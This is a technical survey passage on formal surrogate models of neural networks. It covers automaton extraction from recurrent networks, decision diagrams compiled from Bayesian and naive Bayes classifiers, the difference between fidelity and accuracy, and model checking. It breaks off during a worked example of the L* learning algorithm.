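# Formal surrogate models of neural networks: automata extracted from recurrent networks and decision graphs compiled from Bayesian and neural classifiers

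## What a formal surrogate is and what it is for

A formal surrogate is a simpler mathematical object, such as a finite automaton or a decision graph, that an analyst studies in place of a trained model. The model is typically a neural network or a probabilistic classifier with many real-valued parameters. The surrogate has finitely many parts, so exact algorithms can answer questions about it that nobody can settle by running the model. Researchers get surrogates in two main ways. They can learn an automaton from a network that reads sequences, though it usually agrees with the network only approximately. They can also compile a classifier with a fixed list of yes-no features into a decision graph that makes the same decision on every input. In both cases, the analyst must then determine which conclusions about the surrogate also hold for the model.

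Anyone with a copy of a network can compute its output on a given input, but the properties people care about concern all inputs, which is why a surrogate is needed. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two examples: small changes to an image should not overturn its classification, and a credit decision should not depend on a sensitive attribute. Testing settles such a claim only for the inputs tested. A classifier with 30 yes-no features has about a billion possible inputs, which a computer can still enumerate. With 100 features there are about 10^30, too many to enumerate, and a network that reads strings of any length has infinitely many. Checking a claim about all of them requires an object that an algorithm can search exhaustively without listing the inputs.

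### Recurrent networks and finite automata

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, after each symbol. A start vector h₀, an update function f and an output function g define the network. On a string x₁x₂…xₙ, it computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) for each symbol in turn and then outputs g(hₙ). *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and restricts g to the values 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). The language of a network R, written L(R), is the set of strings it accepts.

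For example, suppose a network's hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, which both start at 0. Each input symbol x is 0 or 1. At each step, the network sets the new a to x and the new b to max(0, 2b + a + x − 1). It accepts the string if b is 0 at the end. Since a records the last symbol, b stays at 0 until two 1s arrive in a row, then becomes 1 and can never return to 0. So the network accepts exactly the binary strings with no two consecutive 1s. It can also reach infinitely many hidden states, because b can grow without limit once it leaves 0.

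A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has the same anatomy with a finite set of states in place of the vectors. It consists of that finite set, a start state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a subset of accepting states. Three states suffice for the same language:

| State | String read so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
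| A (start) | no 11, and empty or ending in 0 | A | B | yes |
| B | no 11, ending in 1 | A | C | yes |
| C | contains 11 | C | C | no |

Starting in A, the automaton reads 0101, moves through A, B, A and B, and accepts. On 0110 it moves through A, B, C and C, and rejects. In *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, Weiss (2021) matches the parts of the network one to one with those of an automaton, with hidden vectors corresponding to states, h₀ to the start state, and the output layer to the accept-or-reject label. Bollig treats the network itself as an automaton with infinitely many states.

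### When two partial inputs may share a state

A theorem of Myhill and Nerode explains how three states can replace infinitely many vectors. Two strings u and v are equivalent for a language L if, for every continuation w, the strings uw and vw are both in L or both outside it. Equivalent strings can share a state because no continuation distinguishes them, while strings that are not equivalent must have different states. A language therefore has a DFA exactly when it has finitely many equivalence classes, and, as *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) shows, the automaton with one state per class has the fewest states possible. This smallest automaton is unique up to renaming of states. Merging the equivalent states of any larger DFA for the language produces it in time polynomial in the number of states, according to *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages,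 and Grammars* (2019).

The no-consecutive-1s language has three classes, so no two-state automaton can recognize it. The empty string and the string 1 are in different classes because appending a 1 to the empty string gives 1, which is in the language, while appending a 1 to 1 gives 11, which is not. The string 11 is in a third class because it is already outside the language. Every other string behaves like one of these three.

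*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which reads automata off hidden states, relies on one direction of this principle, that if two strings lead to the same vector, no continuation can separate them. The converse fails in the network above, where 11 leads to (1, 1) and 110 leads to (0, 2), yet no continuation separates the two strings. Extracting an automaton from a trained network is largely a search for groups of vectors that no continuation separates, and the vectors alone do not reveal these groups. A finite grouping may not exist. A network that accepted exactly the strings of correctly balanced brackets would need a separate class for each number of brackets still open. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that recurrent architectures generally can go beyond what finite automata express, and for a network that does, every DFA is at best an approximation.

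### The fixed-length counterpart

Many classifiers take a fixed list of features, such as the results of n medical tests, rather than a sequence. If the features are yes-no and one fixes an order for them, an input is a binary string of length n, and an automaton for strings of that length becomes a decision graph. The standard form is the ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) defines it as a directed acyclic graph in which each inner node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends in a terminal node labeled with the function's value. Three reductions make the graph as small as that order permits: merging terminals with the same label, merging nodes that test the same variable and have the same successors, and deleting any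 test whose two edges lead to the same node.

Five of the eight binary strings of length three have no consecutive 1s. The OBDD for this language first tests x₁. If x₁ is 0, it tests x₂; a 0 leads to "accept", because x₃ can then take either value, and a 1 leads to a test of x₃. If x₁ is 1, a different node tests x₂, with a 0 leading to "accept" and a 1 to "reject". The graph has four test nodes and two terminals. The smallest DFA for these five strings has seven states, and the OBDD omits only the one that reads x₃ when its value no longer matters. *Finite Universes*, a set of lecture slides on fixed-length languages, derives the smallest decision diagram in general by deleting such states from the smallest DFA.

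OBDDs share nodes by the same rule. In a diagram that keeps tests that don't affect the result, as *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) explains, each node stands for the function that remains after fixing the variables above it. Two partial inputs lead to the same node when they leave the same function. The OBDD of a function is therefore unique for a given variable order, and two classifiers make identical decisions exactly when their diagrams have the same shape and labels.

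An OBDD also requires a choice of variable order, which can greatly affect its size. Bryant gives the example of a function that is true when a₁ and b₁ are both true, or a₂ and b₂ are, and so on for n pairs. Testing each a next to its b takes 2n nodes. Testing all the a's first takes 2(2ⁿ − 1), because the graph must distinguish every combination of a values until it tests the b's. For ten pairs, the first order takes 20 nodes and the second takes 2,046. Some functions, including the middle bits of integer multiplication, need exponentially many nodes in any order.

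### Fidelity is not accuracy

A surrogate's fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the model on a stated set or distribution of inputs. Accuracy measures agreement with the true answers instead, so a surrogate that reproduces the model's errors is faithful to the model but inaccurate on those inputs.

Suppose a network should accept only strings with no two consecutive 1s, but after training it rejects only strings that contain 111. Of the 16 strings of length four, 8 belong to the intended language and the network accepts 13. It is wrong on 5, so its accuracy is 11/16, or 69%. A four-state DFA for "no 111" has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 69%, while the three-state DFA in the table above has a fidelity of 69% and an accuracy of 100%. The three-state DFA describes the rule the designer intended. The four-state DFA is the better surrogate for studying the network, even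 though it gives more wrong answers, because it describes the rule the network learned.

Fidelity also depends heavily on the inputs. On uniformly random strings of length 20, the fidelity of the three-state automaton to the same network rises to 80%, and at length 50 it is about 98%, because nearly every long random string contains 111 and both machines reject it. Fidelity and test accuracy therefore mean little unless the input distribution is stated. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata from networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test data and found that some of the networks had not learned the intended language. Careful papers report fidelity and accuracy separately. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*,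 used the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over two symbols that are the standard test set in this field. Their network for the sixth language was 99.89% accurate, and the automaton they extracted from it had a measured fidelity of 100%.

### Model checking

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether every behaviour of a finite-state model satisfies a specification. When the model M and the specification S are both automata, the algorithm checks whether S accepts every string that M accepts, written L(M) ⊆ L(S). It runs the two side by side from their start states and explores all reachable pairs of states. A reachable pair in which M accepts and S rejects gives a counterexample. If there is no such pair, the inclusion holds for strings of every length. With the four-state surrogate as M and the three-state automaton as S, there are at most twelve pairs, and the search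 finds the counterexample 11 after two steps. The network also accepts 11 when run on it, which confirms the error. If the analyst had used the three-state automaton as the surrogate, the check would have passed and the faulty network would have gone into use.

The specification need not describe the task completely. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of a network that should recognize valid XML documents. No finite automaton can capture validity, but an automaton can express the necessary condition that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. One can then check that the network rejects every document that violates this condition.

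### Four grades of agreement

The relation between a surrogate and the original model comes in four grades. The grade determines what we can conclude about the original when a check of the surrogate finds no counterexample. If the check does find one, running the original once on that input shows whether it is real, whatever the grade. The counterexample is spurious if the original meets the specification on that input.

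Under *exact equality*, the surrogate and the original give the same output on every input, so anything true of the surrogate's decisions is also true of the original's. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, show this with a classifier that reports a pregnancy when the probability given three tests passes a threshold such as 90%. Their OBDD makes the same decision as the classifier for all eight possible sets of results. The diagram keeps only the decisions and not the probabilities, so finding out how close a patient came to the threshold requires the original classifier.

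*One-sided over-approximation* is weaker than equality. The surrogate must accept everything that the original accepts, but it may accept more. If the surrogate accepts no forbidden string, neither does the original, so over-approximation supports safety claims as well as equality does. It does not support claims that the original accepts some string, and counterexamples may be spurious because the original may reject a string that the surrogate accepts. The guarantee must also cover the original itself, not just a sample of its behaviour. The automata of Slimi and colleagues over-approximate only the sample. They accept every string in the sample that the network accepted, but if the sample is too small they can reject other strings that the network accepts.

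*Statistical agreement under a stated distribution* requires that the surrogate and the original rarely disagree on inputs drawn from that distribution, rather than never. If they disagree with probability at least ε, the chance that n independent draws show no disagreement is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). So if (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws all agree, the probability of disagreement is below ε with confidence 1 − δ. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With ε and δ both at 0.0005, it takes about 15,200 strings. If model checking also shows that the surrogate satisfies the specification, then the surrogate rejects every forbidden string. Any forbidden string that the network accepts is therefore a disagreement, so the total probability of such strings is below ε, with the same confidence.

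That bound is weaker than it may sound, because it can hold even if the network fails on every long string. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate test strings by adding random symbols and stopping with a fixed probability p before each one. If p is 0.1, the average length is 9, and strings of 100 or more symbols have a total probability of about 0.00003. A network could violate its specification on all of them and still meet a bound of 0.0005. Extraction also often tests several candidates and keeps the first that passes, which makes it more likely that a bad candidate passes by chance. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025), on automata with extra cells for storing numbers from the input, deals with this by splitting the permitted failure probability over the rounds of testing. The paper also states that its robustness theorem applies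 to the automaton, so the network may still change its answer on a slightly altered input where the automaton does not.

The lowest grade is *agreement on a test set*, which means that the surrogate matched the original on some set of inputs that was not a random sample from any stated distribution. A proof about the surrogate then implies nothing about the original on any other input, though it can still suggest suspicious inputs to try. Much applied work is at this grade, including some that verifies the surrogate extensively. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a camera-based emergency-braking system and replaces the camera with a learned image generator. On the grayscale version of the problem, the procedure reaches a verdict for every region of the state space, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left undecided.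 But the guarantees hold for the system with the generator in it, and the evidence that the generator resembles the camera is a comparison with held-out frames.

### Why Bayesian networks belong here

A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents in the graph. It classifies by computing the probability of a class from the observed features and comparing it with a threshold. Its numbers have a definite meaning as probabilities, unlike a neural network's weights, which generally have no such meaning. Compiling Bayesian network classifiers into decision graphs and extracting automata from recurrent networks belong together because both turn a numerical classifier into a discrete object by merging partial inputs that lead to the same output however they are completed. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and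 Darwiche, 2012; first presented in 2003) did this for naive Bayes classifiers and showed that the resulting graph can stay small even when there are far too many possible inputs to list.

There is also a direct mathematical link between naive Bayes classifiers and neurons. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that the features are independent of one another once the class is known. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the class are then the log of the prior odds plus one term for each feature that depends only on that feature's value. The classifier outputs yes when this sum reaches the log-odds of the threshold. With yes-no features, this means comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a constant, as a neuron with a step output does. Conversely, a suitable choice of probabilities yields any set of weights. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, uses this correspondence to extend the compilation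 of naive Bayes classifiers to neurons, and from there to networks of neurons with binary inputs.

The pregnancy classifier illustrates how close the two settings are. Its prior probability is 0.87, a log-odds of 1.90, and its threshold is 0.90, a log-odds of 2.20. A positive first test and a negative second one bring the probability to 0.948, a log-odds of 2.90. The opposite results bring it to 0.924, a log-odds of 2.50. The running log-odds total can be read as a one-number hidden state, updated after each test. Darwiche points out that, for either result of the third test, both totals lead to the same decision, so both patients reach the same node in the decision graph.

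## Building an automaton from a recurrent network's hidden states

The oldest extraction method works on the hidden vectors. An analyst runs strings through the trained network, records the hidden vector after each symbol, and divides the space of vectors into finitely many cells. Each cell becomes a state of the automaton. The start state is the cell containing the network's initial vector, and a state is accepting if the network accepts at the vectors recorded in that cell. If reading a symbol takes the network from a vector in one cell to a vector in another, the automaton has a transition on that symbol from the first cell's state to the second's. Minimization then merges states that accept exactly the same continuations.

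Take again the network with two hidden numbers, a and b, that accepts binary strings with no two consecutive 1s. To keep b bounded, let its new value be 2b + a + x − 1, cut off at 0 below and at 1 above, and let the network accept when b is under 1/2. Cutting both axes at 1/2 gives four cells:

| Cell | First vector (a, b) to reach it | Next cell on 0 | Next cell on 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
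| 1 (start) | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | no |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 4 | 3 | no |

Cells 3 and 4 both reject, and all their transitions lead to cell 3 or cell 4. Minimization merges them, leaving the three-state automaton for the language.

### From clusters to complete automata

The method relies on a trained network's hidden vectors forming groups. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) found such groups in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 random strings from a small finite-state grammar. They counted a string as accepted if the network predicted each of its letters as a possible next letter. On 70,000 random test strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, the network made no mistakes. When they sorted the hidden vectors by similarity,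 the groups matched the nodes of the grammar.

However, the vectors lined up clearly with the nodes only when the network had no more hidden units than the task required. With more units, the network could pass the same tests, but its vectors also kept information about the path it had taken to reach a node. So a network can behave exactly like a finite automaton even when an analyst cannot easily sort its hidden vectors into the automaton's states.

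Giles and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, moved from finding clusters to extracting complete automata. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure in detail. They divide the output range of each hidden neuron into q equal intervals and explore the resulting grid breadth-first from the start vector. Whenever a symbol takes the network into an unvisited cell, they add a state to the automaton. They keep only the first vector to reach each cell and explore onward from that vector. The search stops when it finds no new cells. In their worked example, with two neurons and q = 3, the search visits six of the nine cells and yields an automaton that rejects exactly the strings containing 000.

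Different values of q can give different automata. Omlin and Giles increase q from 2 and keep the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. To test this rule, they generated a random ten-state DFA and trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden neurons, on 1,000 strings labeled by the DFA. On random strings of length 100, the networks misclassified 4.6% on average, and the automata chosen by the rule misclassified 0.02%. Automata from finer grids that also fitted the training strings misclassified 2.0%.

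The automaton's higher accuracy is useful for learning the grammar but a problem for studying the network. If the network errs on 4.6% of strings and the automaton on 0.02%, the two must disagree on at least about 4.6% of strings. The selection rule cannot detect this disagreement because it checks only the training strings, which are short.

The two-number network shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose training left one weight slightly off, so that the new b is 2b + a + 1.001x − 1, with the same cut-offs. The exploration visits the same four cells and returns the same automaton. But as the network reads 101010…, b roughly doubles at each step (0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.010, 0.021, …) and reaches 0.682 after ten symbols. The network therefore rejects 1010101010, which the automaton accepts. The exploration missed this error, which a safety check would need to find, because it restarted from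 the first vector in each cell and so discarded the accumulated drift. Omlin and Giles likewise attribute their networks' errors on long strings to internal states that become less stable as strings grow.

### Grids, clusters and their cost

Dividing the range of each of d neurons into q intervals gives a grid of q^d cells. Eight neurons give 256 cells at q = 2 and 100 million at q = 10. A network with 100 hidden neurons, which is small by current standards, has about 1.3 × 10^30 cells even at q = 2. The breadth-first search creates only the cells it reaches, but a finer grid can still split one useful state into a great many. A uniform grid also divides every neuron's range equally finely, whether or not that neuron matters to the decision. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead start with a coarse partition and refine it only where it conflicts with a candidate automaton.

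Clustering divides the hidden-state space according to where the recorded vectors lie. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one, so the automaton has at most k states regardless of the dimension of the space. Vectors in the same cluster may lead to different clusters on the same symbol. The analyst then usually keeps only the most frequent transition, which can discard rare but real behaviour.

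Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how well k-means works on different kinds of network. They used the seven Tomita grammars and trained every network to 100% accuracy on its training strings. With ten random starts and every k from 3 to 15, they extracted 130 automata for each combination of network and grammar. Grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and grammar 6 requires the two counts to differ by a multiple of 3. On these two grammars, only the second-order network and a network that approximates it ever yielded the correct automaton. The second-order network multiplies hidden values by input values, so it in effect has a separate weight matrix for each symbol; the other network approximates this multiplication. Simple recurrent networks and the gated LSTM and GRU networks failed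 on both grammars.

Some of the failures did not show in the average accuracy. On grammar 2, automata from simple recurrent networks were close to 100% accurate on average, yet only about one in ten was correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that gated networks may encode states in ways that straight-line distance does not separate, in which case k-means would fail to find the states even if they exist.

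Training probably mattered as much as the kind of network. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) ran k-means with k = 20 on simple recurrent networks and recovered the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6, including the two on which such networks had failed in 2018. They trained the networks on strings of length 100, with a label for every prefix, and continued for about 20 epochs after the networks reached full accuracy. Their k-means automata still failed on grammar 7, with 57% accuracy.

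### Whether the states are really there

Casey (1996) gave the main theoretical reason to expect automaton states in a recurrent network's hidden space. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* proves that if a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, its state space must mirror the structure of the smallest automaton for that computation. Robustly means that the network still answers correctly when a small amount of noise disturbs its hidden vector at each step. Each state of the smallest automaton then has its own, non-overlapping region of hidden space.

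A state's region is the set of hidden vectors the network can reach, under any permitted noise, on strings that lead to that state. Two regions cannot share a vector, because no continuation can distinguish strings that lead to the same vector.

Noise also gives each region a minimum size, which limits how many fit. Suppose two neurons have outputs between 0 and 1, and noise can shift each by up to 0.05, both at the start and after every symbol. Each region then contains a square of side 0.1, and all these squares lie within a square of side 1.1. At most 121 of them fit without overlapping, so the network cannot robustly recognize a language that needs more than 121 states. In general, a noisy network with a bounded hidden space can recognize only regular languages, the ones that finite automata recognize. Casey's original proof of that corollary was technically incorrect, and *Correction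 to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* addresses the flaw.

Casey's theorem assumes that the network is robust to noise, which a trained network may not be. The two-number network is not robust even with exact weights. It recognizes its language perfectly without noise, but any error in b doubles at each step on alternating strings. The theorem also does not specify the shape of the regions. The region of hidden space that corresponds to one automaton state may be curved or split into several pieces, and neither a grid nor k-means is guaranteed to find its boundaries.

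Kolen's *Fool's Gold* had already raised a more basic objection. It describes two conditions under which extraction returns an illusory finite-state description. The first is sensitivity to initial conditions, where vectors that start in the same cell can drift far apart, as b did above, so a cell may have no single next cell. The second is that the discrete description can come from the observer's measurements rather than from the network.

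A network that reads strings over a single symbol illustrates the second condition. Let its hidden state be a point on a circle that starts at 0° and turns by 100° at each symbol, and let it accept when the angle is below 180°. If the analyst divides the circle into three equal sectors, the first symbol leaves the point in the starting sector, so the search stops with one state that accepts everything. Four sectors give a cycle of four states, which agrees with the network on strings of up to eight symbols and fails at nine. Twelve sectors give nine states, but the smallest correct automaton has 18. If the turn were an angle that never brought the point back exactly to its start, every partition would still produce a finite automaton, but no finite automaton would be correct.

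Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, point out that second-order networks trained on positive and negative examples can induce languages that are not regular.

Casey's and Kolen's results are compatible. A robust network has real states to find, but extraction returns an automaton whether or not the network has them. Extracting an automaton is therefore no evidence that the network computes like one. It is better evidence if the minimized automaton stays the same over a range of q, which Omlin and Giles found can happen, and if it still agrees with the network on strings much longer than those used to build it. Neither check is proof. In the circle example, dividing the circle into four, five, six or eight sectors gives the same wrong four-state cycle.

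### Merging states instead of cutting up the space

Merrill and Tsilivis start from strings rather than from the hidden space. They run a sample of strings through the network and build a prefix tree, with one node for each distinct prefix. Each node stores the network's accept-or-reject decision and its hidden vector. The tree reproduces the network's decisions on the sample but does not generalize to other strings. They then merge nodes that have the same decision and whose vectors point in nearly the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 1 − κ for a small tolerance κ). Merging a node with one of its descendants creates a loop, which lets the automaton handle strings of any length. Finally, they minimize the automaton.

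For the two-number network with exact weights, the strings 01, 10 and 11 are enough to build an automaton that is correct for all binary strings. They give a tree with six nodes, one each for the empty string, 0, 1, 01, 10 and 11. The empty string, 0 and 10 share the vector (0, 0), while 1 and 01 share (1, 0), and 11 has (1, 1). Merging nodes with the same vector leaves three states, which inherit their transitions from the tree. No sampled string continues beyond 11, so that state has no outgoing transitions. By the method's convention, the automaton rejects a string if it has no transition for the next symbol.

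The tolerance κ replaces q as the setting that matters. On grammar 2, which consists of repetitions of ab, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A very strict κ gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimization reduced to two states. Too strict a tolerance therefore does little harm if the sample is large enough, but no later step can restore the distinctions lost when the tolerance is too loose.

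Merrill and Tsilivis also give a condition under which merging is safe. They compare the network with a saturated version of itself, in which every neuron outputs exactly 1 or −1. The saturated network has finitely many hidden vectors, so it is a finite automaton. Suppose the original network's d-dimensional hidden vectors, scaled to length 1, lie within ε of their saturated versions. Then two vectors that pass the similarity test belong to the same saturated state whenever √κ < √2(1/√d − ε). With 100 hidden neurons and their usual κ of 0.01, the condition holds if ε is below about 0.029. In practice they did not need to measure ε, since a small κ followed by minimization worked. But the guarantee applies to the saturated network, which can still differ from the real one on long strings if small deviations build up.

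With 300 sampled strings of length 10, the method recovered the correct automaton in all five runs for grammars 1 to 6 and in three of five for grammar 7, where accuracy averaged 99.6%. The test used 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. Because the networks had reached 100% accuracy, the automata's accuracy is nearly the same as their fidelity to the networks. A perfect score on 1,000 random strings implies, with 95% confidence, that the automaton and the network disagree on fewer than 0.3% of strings from that distribution, but it is much weaker evidence about strings of length 1,000.

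### Real-valued inputs

A network that reads sensor values has infinitely many possible symbols, so the same symbol would almost never occur twice in a prefix tree over them. Slimi and colleagues avoid this by using lattice automata, whose transitions carry intervals (or boxes, for vectors) instead of single symbols. The analyst first divides the possible inputs into a few classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. If four traces begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, all in the non-negative class, the tree gets one transition labeled [1.4, 3.39]. Each node stores a box that contains all the hidden vectors observed there. The algorithm merges nodes that have the same decision and whose box centres point in similar directions, and it widens the intervals as it merges transitions.

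If two traces pass through the same sequence of classes but the network accepts one and rejects the other, no automaton over those classes can be faithful, and the analyst has to start again with smaller classes. The sample must cover the inputs. For example, before any merging, the four traces above give an automaton that rejects every string starting with 5, because 5 lies outside the observed interval.

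Slimi and colleagues report 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita grammars, with automata of one to four states, not counting a state for strings already certain to be rejected. They then replaced the two symbols of each grammar with the intervals from −10 to 0 and from 0 to 10, retrained the networks, and again measured 100% fidelity with automata of the same sizes. Extraction took a few seconds.

The benchmark does not test the difficult part of the real-valued problem, which is finding where a network draws its boundaries. The algorithm is given the two intervals that define the languages as its classes, so the task reduces to the original one with two symbols. In an application, nobody knows the boundaries in advance. If a network had learned to switch at 0.1 instead of at 0, only 0.5% of inputs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 would fall in the gap, and a modest sample could miss them.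 The Tomita grammars also have tiny automata, and nearly all the networks had learned them perfectly. A perfect score on them is weak evidence of how well the method would work on networks that need hundreds of states, read large alphabets, or have learned something that is not regular, which are the networks for which a surrogate would be most useful.

### States also merge during training

Merrill and Tsilivis noticed that automata become easier to extract from a network if training continues after it reaches full accuracy. For grammar 6, they compared the same network after 2 epochs and after 20. Both versions were 100% accurate on the development set, but the later one gave the correct automaton from far fewer strings. They suggested that training itself merges redundant states.

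*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* follows this process on the streaming parity task, in which a network must report after each symbol whether it has read an odd number of 1s. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 units and was trained on all sequences of up to ten symbols. The study extracted an automaton at every epoch, treating hidden vectors within a small distance of one another as a single state. At first the automaton had few states, because the small random weights kept all vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence. The states began to merge around the time the training error reached zero. Once the automaton was finite, the network solved the task at every length tested, up to 10,000.

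The explanation comes from a simplified model of how gradient descent moves two nearby hidden vectors. Suppose the training data require the same outputs after both vectors on each of N shared continuations. Let D be the initial squared distance between the vectors, V the initial mean squared difference between the outputs they lead to, and c a ratio of learning rates. The model predicts that the squared distance ends at D − cNV/D, or at zero if that is negative. Vectors are therefore more likely to merge when there is more data or when they start closer together. If the required outputs differ on some continuation, the distance stays above zero. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output, as the Myhill–Nerode theorem requires of strings that share a state. The model treats each pair in isolation, so it leaves out interactions across the whole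 network. It also leaves out regularization and noise.

Many pairs of states that could have merged did not, especially those reached by short sequences. The final automaton had far more states than the two that parity needs, but minimization reduced it to those two. When the training set was too small or the initial weights too large, the states never merged enough. These networks fit all their training data but did no better than chance on sequences of length 100. An automaton extracted from one of them would be a memorized tree, and this could not be detected from the network's training accuracy.

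### Training a network to be discrete

One can also train extra layers to produce the cells instead of searching for them after training. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for networks that play video games. Their quantized bottleneck is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a vector into a short code and reconstructs the vector from it. Each entry of the code is −1, 0 or 1. They trained one bottleneck for the hidden vectors and another for the features computed from the screen, inserted both into the playing network, and fine-tuned the combination. All of the network's memory then passes through a discrete code, so one can extract a Moore machine whose states specify the player's actions. Twenty entries allow about 3.5 billion codes, but a trained player uses only a fraction of them.

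The method worked on six Atari games and sometimes produced very small machines. A perfect policy for Pong needed only three memory states and ten discrete observations. However, the machine describes the fine-tuned network, which may act differently from the original. Another neural network still translates each screen into one of the ten observations, so an exact analysis of the three-state machine covers the player's memory but not how it processes the screen.

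Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, re-examined these machines and found a problem with the last step, minimization. It merges states that lead to the same actions, even if the player reaches them in situations with different meanings in the game. The researchers instead started from the unminimized machine and applied only reductions that preserve the policy's main decision points, using seven Atari games and three control tasks. The minimized machine is still suitable for checking a property of the actions because it acts identically, but it can mislead someone who wants to know why the player acts as it does.

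A table of states also becomes unreadable when the network does arithmetic. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that writes a Python program instead. MIPS looks for a regular lattice in the hidden vectors and uses an integer autoencoder to replace each vector with a few whole numbers. It then searches for a Boolean or integer formula that reproduces the updates, so a rule such as "add the two bits and the carry" can replace a list of transitions. On 62 algorithmic tasks that recurrent networks can learn, MIPS found a correct program for 32. OpenAI's GPT-4, asked to write the programs itself, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not.

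These tasks have short exact solutions, but natural language mostly does not. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) applied clustering to real language data to build transducers, which are automata that output a string as they read one. To encourage finite-state behaviour, they trained the network to predict an output at every step and penalized weights that amplify small differences between hidden vectors. After k-means, they split any cluster whose members clearly differed in their next transition.

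The results varied widely with the task. For inflecting Cebuano words, the extracted transducer was 86.5% accurate on held-out data, the same as a handwritten one, but it had 280 states while the handwritten one had 30. For Swahili, the extracted transducer was 53% accurate and the handwritten one 100%. Converting spelling to pronunciation went worse, with accuracies from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. One reason is that the network reads from left to right and must output a sound before it reads the letters that determine it, as with the c in "cat" and "cent". These figures compare the transducers with the correct answers, so they don't measure how closely each transducer matches its network.

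## Learning an automaton by querying the network

Extracting an automaton from hidden vectors requires guessing which vectors belong together. Querying the network's decisions avoids this guess, because two runs show whether the network classifies two strings differently once the same continuation is added to both. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that uses such tests to find the smallest DFA for an unknown regular language. L* also needs to check whether a proposed DFA agrees with the target language on every string, which nobody can do exactly for a network. Two groups applied L* to trained recurrent networks in 2018, and they differ in how they replace this check.

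### The observation table

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a complete automaton, the hypothesis, classifies every string correctly. If it does not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis misclassifies.

The algorithm records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, with rows labeled by prefixes and columns by suffixes. The entry for prefix u and suffix v is 1 if the string uv is in the language and 0 otherwise. If two prefixes have different rows, at least one suffix tried so far completes one of them to a string in the language but not the other, so the two prefixes must lead to different states. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that may serve as states. The lower part holds every string formed by adding one symbol to an upper prefix,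 unless that string is already in the upper part. The table starts with the empty string as its only upper prefix and only suffix.

L* can read an automaton off the table once the table has two properties:

- It is *closed* if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If one does not, some transition leads to a state that is missing. L* moves that prefix to the upper part and adds its one-symbol extensions below.
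- It is *consistent* if any two upper prefixes with the same row still have the same row after both are extended by the same symbol. If symbol a breaks this rule in column v, the two prefixes only looked alike. L* adds the suffix av as a new column, which separates them.

The hypothesis has one state for each distinct row in the upper part. The row of the empty string gives the start state, and a state accepts if its row's entry under the empty suffix is 1. Reading symbol a in the state of prefix u leads to the state whose row matches the row of ua. L* then makes an equivalence query. If it gets a counterexample, it adds the string and all its prefixes to the upper part, fills in the new entries and repairs the table again.

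### A worked run

Suppose a network accepts exactly the binary strings with no two consecutive 1s. The first table has a single column and three rows, for the empty string, 0 and 1, and all three entries are 1. The table is closed and consistent, so the first hypothesis has one state and accepts every binary string.

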